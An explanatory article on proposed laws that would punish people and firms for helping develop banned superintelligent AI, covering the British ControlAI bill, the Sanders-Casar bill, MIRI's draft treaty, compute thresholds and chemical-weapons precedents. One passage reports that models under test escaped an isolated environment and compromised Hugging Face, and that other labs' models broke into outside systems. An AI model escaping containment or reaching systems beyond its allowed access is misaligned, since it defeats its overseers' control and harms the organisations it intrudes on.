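# Laws forbidding people and companies to assist restricted AI development

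## What is a duty not to assist restricted AI development?

A duty not to assist is a legal obligation not to contribute to someone else's activity. States have long imposed such duties around weapons, terrorism and trade with sanctioned countries. For example, a company that supplies chemicals for a weapon can face prosecution, and its staff prison, even if someone else built the weapon. In artificial intelligence, the duty would bind the people and firms that support a project as well as those that run it. Restricted AI development means AI training, research or deployment that a law or treaty forbids or allows only under licence. The developer is the person or body that does that work. A helper is anyone who supplies the developer with goods, computing, money, labour or knowledge.

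The restriction under debate is mostly a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across most intellectual fields. Supporters argue that safeguards must be in place before AI becomes too capable for anyone to manage. Critics answer that a country that slows down will fall behind its competitors. Assistance matters to both sides because a ban will fail if suppliers keep serving a laboratory abroad, but extending the ban to suppliers and other helpers increases its burden by covering firms and people who train no models.

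### The law in December 2026

No country appears to have enacted a general ban on assisting the development of superintelligence. The evidence is strongest for Britain and for US federal law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and both versions were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists only one enacted federal statute, on non-consensual sexual images. The tracker is selective, but it would probably have included a general ban.

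In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a superintelligence bill on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government refused, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but press coverage does not establish what happened that day. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Five days after the planned debate, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Burnham then proposed four safeguards for a G20 agreement in 2027, none of which is a ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as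 Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

English-language coverage of US states, EU member states and Asian legislatures is much thinner, so a narrow or very recent measure there could have gone unnoticed. US export controls already forbid some kinds of help to foreign AI projects, but these restrictions depend on the item, destination, recipient and end use, and include no general rule about superintelligence.

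### Why a ban on developers alone leaves gaps

A law that binds only developers works when the state can reach the developer. If the laboratory is abroad, the state may have nobody to prosecute, even though several of the laboratory's suppliers do business on the state's territory. Frontier laboratories rely heavily on such suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Google is the main exception, since it designs its own chips and, by Epoch AI's estimates, held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025. A company can also be both a developer and a supplier, as SpaceX is when it trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

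Chips are the easiest input to police because so few companies supply what is needed to make them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a single-author preprint, measured market concentration for the main industrial inputs with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, scores 4,174, because three firms make all of it. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic into a working chip, scores 8,100, with about 90% of it at TSMC in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print leading-edge chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20. Each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export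 rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

However, that concentration is in manufacturing, and finished chips can pass through distributors and resellers that none of these figures cover. A state that wants to police a bottleneck also needs the cooperation of the state where the bottleneck is located. Researchers disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last. The nuclear comparison includes a judgement that the concentration is unlikely to change for the foreseeable future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious because China is investing to end its dependence, although it also cites an assessment that Chinese self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the narrow supply chain as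 an asset that governments should preserve through export controls on chipmaking equipment. A duty on chip sellers could therefore be very effective now but become less so over time.

The three largest cloud firms hold 63% of the market in Akimitsu's figures, which gives a concentration index of 1,410, about the same as for a market of seven equal firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI could track in late 2025. Five companies are easy to supervise, but a duty that covered only the largest providers of cloud capacity and data centres would leave plenty of capacity for a determined laboratory. The world total is around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Something like 5.8 million of those would be outside the five companies, more than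 three times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

Capital is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates annual spending on this hardware at hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. Banks keep records of payments that large. But it is unclear how many investors a regulator would have to watch, and Akimitsu's index does not cover capital, staff or methods.

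It does have one for developers, which roughly indicates how widely the skills have spread. Based on who releases frontier models, the index was about 490 in 2025, the same as if about twenty organisations had equal shares. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68. Engineers who can do this work have many possible employers, in rival states. Published methods are even harder to restrict, since anyone can copy them and there is no supplier to cut off. The duty is therefore most practical when applied to makers of chips and chipmaking machines, and least practical when applied to engineers and published methods.

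### Offences, duties and penalties

A legislature can criminalise both developing restricted AI and helping to develop it in a single clause. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* by ControlAI, the campaign group behind Sobel's bill, would punish anyone who intentionally engages in activities designed to "develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system. A helper would therefore commit the offence directly.

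The traditional alternative is accomplice liability, under which a helper's guilt usually depends on someone else's crime. This works poorly when the laboratory is abroad, because if its own state permits the training and the helper's state has no power over it, there may be no crime for the helper to be an accomplice to. A free-standing duty avoids this problem because the legislature can forbid the help itself, whether or not the developer broke any law that applied to it.

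A duty to refrain requires the helper to stop helping or never start, while a duty to report requires it to tell the authorities what it knows or suspects. The ControlAI draft contains both, and its reporting clause covers any provider of computing capacity that suspects a customer of using it for an offence, even when the provider has done nothing wrong. A cloud firm that cancels a suspicious contract without telling the authorities has met the duty to refrain, but the customer can then sign with another firm. A report would allow the authorities to warn other providers.

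Penalties come through different channels:

- Criminal liability means prosecution, a high standard of proof and possibly prison. The ControlAI draft goes up to life imprisonment for individuals. Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
- Civil liability usually means a payment, on a lower standard of proof. The same draft uses civil penalties for providers that neglect their record-keeping and reporting.
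- Administrative liability runs through an agency, which can typically refuse or withdraw a licence without first winning a trial. Under the Sanders and Casar bill companies could lose their authorisation to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Whom a rule binds depends on what kind of instrument it is. A treaty binds the states that join it and, as a general rule, does not bind a chip reseller or an engineer until those states pass laws of their own. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants a halt, has this structure. MIRI's *Summary* explains that each signatory would promise not to build superintelligence and not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to work towards it. A statute, which a legislature passes, turns such a promise into rules for people and companies. Regulations supply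 the detail. A minister or agency makes them under powers that the statute grants, and can usually change them faster than the legislature could amend the statute itself. (The European Union uses the word differently: an EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state.)

### Compute thresholds

All of these instruments must define which AI work is restricted. They usually do this with a compute threshold, so the rules apply when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. These are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

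Crossing such a line is sometimes legal but brings extra duties. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that under the EU AI Act, training above $10^{25}$ operations creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". Developers of models in that class have extra risk-management duties. A US executive order required developers to report training above $10^{26}$ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The proposals are stricter. The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems above $10^{25}$, a figure that the head of a new department would adjust every year. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring above $10^{22}$, ban further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ and ban all training above $10^{24}$. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed $10^{25}$ by 2025, the first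 being GPT-4.

The EU has two methods for estimating a model's total, and *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting frontier models, applies both. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips $N$, the running time $L$ in seconds, each chip's peak speed $H$ and the utilisation $U$, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Take 4,000 chips that run for 60 days, or $5.184 \times 10^{6}$ seconds. *Thomson* gives Nvidia's B200 chip a peak of $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second and assumes 30% utilisation for its smaller model. Then

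$$C = 4{,}000 \times (5.184 \times 10^{6}) \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.30 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25}$$

The other method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data, using $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model trains on). For a model with 150 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives $6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.35 \times 10^{25}$. By either method, the run exceeds $10^{25}$ by 35 to 40%.

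Unlike the developer, a helper generally does not have all of these numbers. A cloud firm can count chips and hours, but it may not know the utilisation. The same 4,000 chips would stay under the limit if utilisation fell below about 21%, and would reach $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ at full utilisation. The firm can therefore be sure only of a range that runs from below the limit to above it.

The threshold also determines how many helpers the law covers. *Thomson* puts its training at $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the same work would need monitoring. It would be illegal if inspectors classed it as further training of an existing model, and so would any help with it that a signatory's law forbade.

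Developers can also get strong models without crossing a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four known techniques: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computation on inference, when the model answers questions. None of the threshold regimes it compares attaches any obligation to inference, so they would not cover a firm that rents out computing capacity only for inference.

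### An invented case

Suppose a group of states signs a treaty banning training above $10^{25}$ operations, and each passes a statute against assisting such training. A laboratory in a state outside the treaty carries out the run of $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations calculated above, which is legal there. Five helpers contribute to the run. "The treaty state" means the signatory that a given helper has some tie to, and "the third country" is a country that has not signed.

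| Helper | Contribution | Tie to the treaty state | What the helper knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm in the third country | Rents out 2,500 of the 4,000 chips for 60 days | Uses chips of treaty-state design and has customers there | The number of chips and hours, but not the purpose |
| Chip reseller in the third country | Sells the laboratory the other 1,500 chips | Bought the chips from a distributor there | Doubts the buyer's story about weather forecasting |
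| Investor in the third country | Pays for the run in return for shares | Sends the money through a bank there | Has read a plan that gives the size of the run |
| Engineer living in the third country | Keeps the run going, working remotely | Is a citizen | Everything |
| Academic | Publishes a method for training one model across distant data centres | Works at a university there | Nothing about the laboratory |

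At 30% utilisation, the cloud firm's chips perform about $8.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations and the reseller's about $5.2 \times 10^{24}$. Neither share reaches the limit by itself. The academic's method lets the laboratory combine them, and distributed training is among the kinds of research that MIRI's draft would restrict.

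## What would current proposals forbid, and whom would they bind?

The three main proposals are Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, the Sanders and Casar bill in the United States, and MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025. Only the British bill covers helpers in any detail. Public accounts of the US bill focus on people who develop or deploy the technology, and MIRI's treaty leaves the rules for helpers to its signatories.

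### The British bill

According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and sees a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The clauses described here come from its May 2026 draft. Sobel's version may differ, although its definition of superintelligence, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, matches the draft's except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities".

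Under clause 3, an AI system counts as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, so it might cover a specialised hacking tool but would exclude a system that outperformed every human scientist and posed no such danger. The draft also leaves open whether a system must be able to overpower or get round all four authorities or only one.

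Besides the intentional form of the main offence, clause 7 creates a reckless form, for people who disregard the risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Most commercial helpers are more exposed to the reckless form, because it doesn't require an aim to help create a superintelligence. A cloud firm rents out chips to make money, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it designed the rental for that purpose.

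Under Clause 8, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that the activity could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, and the person gave that risk too little thought, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person would not have. Someone who never considered the risk can therefore be guilty, so this test is closer to negligence than to what English criminal courts usually mean by recklessness.

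The reasonable person in this test has the defendant's own knowledge, expertise and resources, so a large cloud firm with its own AI researchers would have to meet a higher standard than a small chip reseller. But if the laboratory in the invented case were in Britain (the draft does not cover activities that take place wholly abroad), the reseller's doubts about the laboratory's weather forecasting story could count against it, because the court would have to consider whether the reseller ignored indicators of risk.

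The draft also makes the first condition easier to prove. It presumes a substantial risk if the person's activities materially improved a "precursor skill" or were materially connected with one. The Home Secretary would have to list four such skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. An AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction.

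Current models probably already have the first of them. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. If a cloud firm hosted the training of a successor that was materially better at hacking, a prosecutor could argue that the firm's service had a material connection with the improvement. The presumption could therefore apply to contracts for the next ordinary frontier model, even if no one is close to building a superintelligence.

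Clause 14 makes it a separate offence to automate AI research, which means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research and development with material autonomy. The penalties are the same as for the main offence. The clause does not mention facilitation, so a company that only supplied computing power would probably not commit this offence itself.

### Individuals and their defence

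Clause 22 also treats an individual as having committed an offence if they were partly responsible for another person's offence or took part in activities that contributed to it. The prosecutor does not have to prove a guilty state of mind, but the individual has a defence if they can show all three of the following: that they did not intend to take part in such activities, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

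The engineer in the invented case knows everything and would have no defence. The investor has read a plan that gives the size of the run, but the size alone may not show whether the result could threaten the state. The academic knows nothing about the laboratory and could probably satisfy the first two parts of the defence. The third would be harder to satisfy, because it is not obvious what steps a researcher could take before publishing a general method. A court might avoid the question by finding that publication was too remote from the offence to contribute to it, but the draft gives no test of remoteness.

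Companies cannot use this defence, since clause 22 offers it only to individuals. A cloud firm on trial would have to argue that there was no substantial risk, or that a reasonable firm in its position would have accepted the contract. If the charge were intentional facilitation, clause 7 would also stop the firm from relying on the work's intended benefits or on its own compliance with a voluntary code.

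### What suppliers would have to report

Clause 12 adds record-keeping to the duty to report suspicions. The Home Secretary could designate suppliers of computing, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national supply. A designated supplier would have to keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing each one receives and what it is for, "so far as is known to the provider". It would also have to send the government regular returns showing its total capacity and the share going to its larger customers.

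The reporting duty would also bind suppliers that the Home Secretary has not designated, so it would cover the small chip reseller as well as the cloud firm. Suppliers would not have to investigate, however, and one that asked no questions would have little to record in its register and little reason to suspect anyone. The recklessness offence would give suppliers a reason to enquire, because a firm that made no enquiries might have given the risk too little thought. The Home Secretary would have to publish guidance on what should arouse suspicion, and the proposal's effect would depend heavily on that guidance.

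The reporting duty would not require a supplier to end its contract with a customer it reported, but if the supplier carried on, its report would be evidence that it had suspected an offence. British money-laundering law addresses this problem in the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which lets a firm that reports a suspicion ask for consent to proceed. The draft has no equivalent. It does require the government to make regulations that reduce liability for people who give useful information about someone else's offence before they come under investigation themselves, but reduced liability may not reassure a company that could lose 10% of its worldwide turnover.

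### Penalties for helpers

Helpers and developers face the same maximum penalties, although clause 17 requires the court to consider the offender's role, control over the activity, any senior position and cooperation with the authorities. An engineer would therefore usually expect a shorter sentence than the head of the laboratory. If a company continued the offence, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

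Forfeiture could be a bigger problem for suppliers. After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of any item relevant to the offence, which can include hardware and computing infrastructure. It must then order the items destroyed, unless the authorities need them for evidence or an investigation. The clause does not limit this to the convicted person's own property. Under the current draft, the cloud firm in the invented case could lose 2,500 chips because a court convicted its customer, even if the firm had done nothing wrong.

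The May draft also contains some obvious mistakes. For example, clause 13 makes it an offence for developers to ignore prescribed precautions, but clause 20 attaches the fine to the wrong subsection, which covers a minister's duty to review an assessment. A parliamentary committee could correct that quickly, but the forfeiture clause and the missing defence for companies would need more thought.

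The bill is unlikely to get that far. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks instead of supporting the bill. Sobel has argued that ministers must treat superintelligence as a national security priority and make AI safety part of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He counts more than 125 parliamentarians in the coalition that supports ControlAI's call for binding rules, but their support does not replace government time in the Commons.

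### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

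The account in Tom's Guide adds acquiring and distributing superintelligent systems to the list of forbidden acts. Both additions could affect helpers. For instance, a firm that resold access to a forbidden model might be distributing it. But all four acts concern the system itself, and neither account mentions renting out chips, investing money or supplying staff. Unless the full text covers such help, a helper that supplies only inputs would not directly commit the main offence.

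Such a helper could still be liable in other ways. Federal law already treats anyone who aids and abets a federal crime as if they had committed it, so prosecutors could charge a US cloud firm that knowingly served an illegal US laboratory without a special clause on assistance. The sponsors' summary also lists penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the ban or the pause. A cloud firm that split a large training run between several accounts to hide its size would be an obvious candidate for these penalties.

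Neither route works well against a laboratory abroad, so the sponsors rely on foreign policy for that case. Their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. It would therefore affect an American chip seller only if the executive branch chose to change the seller's export licences.

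The bill would require developers to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and to obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. The British list is similar but adds the acquisition of money. The new department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. That would often require the cooperation of the data centre hosting the system, so cloud firms might end up carrying out the department's orders.

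A cloud firm cannot judge whether a customer's next model will be superintelligent, but under this licensing scheme it can ask to see the customer's authorisation. The British draft has no licence for a supplier to check.

### Who would go to prison?

The maximum prison sentence in the US bill is 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that it would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unaffiliated with a company, who recklessly violate the law. If so, an ordinary engineer employed by a laboratory would seem to avoid prison, while a freelance engineer doing the same work might not. Perhaps the drafters wanted to spare junior staff but still cover people who work alone.

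Some current employees of AI companies, whom the bill would restrict, want it to pass. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), its supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Two supporters are too few to show what the industry's workforce thinks.

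Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The threat is more believable against a specialised laboratory than against a large cloud firm, whose closure would also hurt thousands of unrelated customers. It would have little force against a foreign supplier, since an American court cannot dissolve a company that exists under another country's law. The bill also includes forfeiture of the assets and intellectual property involved, which would be easier to adjust to the size of the offence.

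The 20-year maximum is lower than the Atomic Energy Act's penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though Sanders and Casar describe it as similar to existing penalties for that crime. Under the Act (sections 2122 and 2272 of title 42 of the US Code), anyone who knowingly participates in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison and possibly life. The closest match for the sponsors' figure is section 832 of title 18, which sets a maximum of 20 years for people who willfully participate in the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power or knowingly give it material support.

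The AI bill would punish developers about as severely as current law punishes those who help a terrorist weapons programme, and less severely than current law punishes unauthorised bomb-makers. The bill is harsher in one respect, because it reportedly requires only recklessness, while the nuclear offences require knowledge or willfulness.

The bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors hoped that Democrats would make it a priority if they won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it, and he told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it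 in".

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's treaty avoids the question of what a future system might be able to do by restricting the amount of training. Its limit of $10^{24}$ operations is a tenth of the one in the US House bill. The lower limit makes a large difference to what a cloud firm can know. The firm in the invented case rents out 2,500 chips, and at 30% utilisation they would reach the ban after

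$$\frac{10^{24}}{2{,}500 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.30} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds}$$

or just under seven days. The laboratory wants them for 60. To stay below the limit for the whole contract, it would have to run them at less than 3.5% of their peak speed, which no paying customer would do. Under a limit of $10^{25}$ the firm could not tell whether the training was legal. Under MIRI's limit it could be almost certain that it was not, provided that it knew the customer was training a model and not just running one.

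Getting that certainty would mean covering many more helpers. About 290 of the same chips, running for 60 days, would be enough to reach the ban, and three would reach the monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$. A rule at that level would affect university computing centres and small hosting companies, few of which have compliance departments. Supporters can fairly reply that monitoring is a light burden compared with a ban, but someone would have to do it for every one of these suppliers.

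MIRI's treaty restricts research on distributed training, so under a statute that followed it, the academic's research in the invented case could itself be illegal, whatever anyone later did with it. Under the British draft, a prosecutor would have to connect the published method with a risk of superintelligence or with another person's offence.

Domestic laws carrying out the treaty could vary widely. One state might copy the British draft and punish reckless suppliers, while another might punish only those who know exactly what their customer is doing. A cautious supplier could then move its contracts to the more lenient state without leaving the treaty area. Negotiators could reduce the problem by writing a minimum offence of assistance into the treaty.

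States outside the treaty are a harder problem. MIRI envisions a coalition led by the United States and China, which would include the two largest groups of developers. Coalition members could also put pressure on other states. Clause 32 of ControlAI's British draft would require the government to seek an agreement under which members take measures, together or individually, to induce other states to join. The clause does not specify the measures, which could range from trade benefits to restrictions on chips.

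The political obstacle is currently larger than any of these legal ones. Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his UN speech, Roll Call reported. There is no sign that the US would join such a treaty under him, let alone lead it.

### The dispute over the definition

Critics of a ban can point out that its supporters have not settled on a definition of superintelligence. ControlAI and Sobel have promoted two, one in their bill and another in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. An earlier US bill, S. 2938 of 2025, has a third. According to Congress Docket's copy of the bill, that definition relies partly on long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, while a separate category of advanced AI starts at $10^{26}$ operations.

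Sanders and Casar's definition changed in September. The 3 September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

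| Text | What makes a system superintelligent |
|---|---|
| UK draft bill | It can seriously damage UK security by overpowering or getting round state authorities |
| UK kill-switch amendment | It can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability |
| US bill, summary of 3 September | It matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks (or could easily be made to), or it could disempower humanity |
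| US bill, release of 23 September | It exceeds human performance across most domains, or it could destroy or disempower humanity |

The change from matching to exceeding matters. Many people in the industry call a system that equals human reasoning "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and some think it already exists. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition in favour of the bill, cites OpenAI's president as saying that the AGI era has begun. If he is right, the first definition might have banned existing products. The second gives companies more room, although they could still argue for years about which domains count and how to measure performance in them.

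Supporters answer that some vagueness is normal. According to the Resistbot petition, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. The petition adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good argument for giving a regulator broad powers, because an agency can hire experts, test a model and change its mind before anyone is punished.

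It is a much less convincing argument for prosecuting helpers under the same definition, because all of the definitions in the table depend on what a system can do, and a chip seller has to decide whether to deliver before the system exists. The official guidance and lists of precursor skills in the British draft help, but a supplier still cannot see its customer's test results. A compute limit or a licence describes the danger less well but is a far better rule for a supplier. A law could use the broad definition for the regulator and one of these simpler tests for everyone else.

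### Would the work move abroad?

Opponents also argue that a ban in one country would let another country develop the technology first. Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that no other industry is allowed to set its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

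That is a fair point about voluntary commitments, but it does not address relocation. The sponsors have a better answer, which is that they also want international limits. In *Dem Rep. Casar*, Grabien's transcript of one of his appearances, the congressman compares the agreements he wants with those of the Cold War. The comparison is weak because the superpowers negotiated about weapons they both already had, whereas the bill would have the United States stop first and negotiate afterwards. Supporters might reply that stopping first would show good faith, and that the current race makes an agreement less likely.

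The strength of the objection depends on the country and on how well its law restricts those who help a laboratory. A laboratory that left the United States would still need advanced chips, and the US government already has export controls that it could tighten. A laboratory that left Britain would lose much less, because the British draft does not cover activities wholly outside the UK. Its British engineers could follow it abroad, and its British investors could probably keep funding it. ControlAI answers that a national ban is only the first step. Since Britain has a small share of the world's computing power, that step would be valuable mostly as an example to other countries.

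### What would a ban cost?

A ban could also sacrifice AI's benefits. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects withholding superintelligence for the sake of safety, and wrote in August that the best protection is to "distribute it widely", according to Gizmodo. If he is right, a ban would make the world less safe as well as poorer, because it would leave the technology to whoever broke the rules.

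The sponsors of both bills reply that they do not object to most AI. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity". He regards superintelligence as a separate case because nobody knows how to control it.

That separation is hard to write into a statute. Both bills restrict superintelligence and abilities that may be warning signs of it, some of which are close to useful abilities. The knowledge that helps a model design a biological weapon overlaps with the knowledge that helps it design a drug. A model that can break into a network can also help find the network's weaknesses. ControlAI's draft goes further and would require developers to manage other capabilities that might produce "transferable gains" in a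 listed skill. Under a broad reading, that could include general improvements in programming or scientific reasoning.

The Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for concluding that the precautions go no further than the threat requires, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. These safeguards are sensible, but the law's cost would depend on regulations that nobody has written, so a supplier could not estimate from the draft how much business it would lose.

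Some groups that share the sponsors' fears want a less drastic law. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable, verifiable agreement to end the race.

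## How have weapons bans been made to bind private people?

Weapons treaties bind private people in two stages. States first make promises to one another, and each state then passes a law applying those promises to people and companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out both stages in unusual detail.

### From a promise to a crime

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article I(1)(d) also requires it never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits to a party. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, includes this clause in its checklist for national legislators.

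This wording avoids the problem that accomplice liability has with foreign projects. The clause covers help with anything the treaty forbids its members to do, so it applies even if the recipient is in a country that never joined. An AI treaty with the same wording would cover help for the laboratory in the hypothetical case, even though its training run is legal where it takes place.

Article VII, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and to pass penal laws to enforce this. Each party must also extend those laws to its nationals abroad, but OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) explains that this extension covers only natural persons, meaning human beings. A similar AI treaty would therefore cover the engineer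 in the invented case, who lives outside the treaty area. It would not oblige the engineer's home state to punish a company for work done entirely abroad, although the state could choose to.

Applying the ban to private people is then mostly a matter of drafting. An early model law, quoted in an OPCW paper, begins with "No person shall" and then copies Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention almost word for word. National law also needs definitions, penalties, controls on listed chemicals and a power to make detailed regulations. OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) illustrates how to write such provisions, but warns that its examples are not meant as a model for states to copy.

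States can make the penalties criminal or administrative, and Article VII does not specify a fault standard. National laws can therefore differ as widely as they could under MIRI's draft treaty.

### Gaps in the other treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is much less specific. Article III forbids a party to assist "any State, group of States or international organizations" to acquire biological weapons. That list omits private groups, although the article also bans transfers of the weapons to any recipient. Article IV requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. It does not mention criminal penalties, nationals abroad or assistance.

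A state can therefore join the convention long before it makes assistance a crime. The United States ratified it in 1975 but did not enact a specific criminal statute until 1990.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids assistance, but its Article I applies only to recognised nuclear-weapon states, and no article requires states to pass criminal laws binding individuals. These gaps remain despite wide membership. VERTIC (2025) counts 193 parties to the chemical convention, 190 to the nuclear treaty and 189 to the biological convention.

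In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540*, which requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover anyone who assists or finances these activities, or takes part as an accomplice. A separate paragraph requires states to control exports and goods in transit, along with related funds and services.

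The resolution added a duty to legislate against assistance with all three kinds of weapon, even for states that had refused to join the treaties. Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) explains that existing treaties did not cover individuals and sub-state groups. The treaties did not bind them directly, but the chemical convention already required its member states to pass penal laws.

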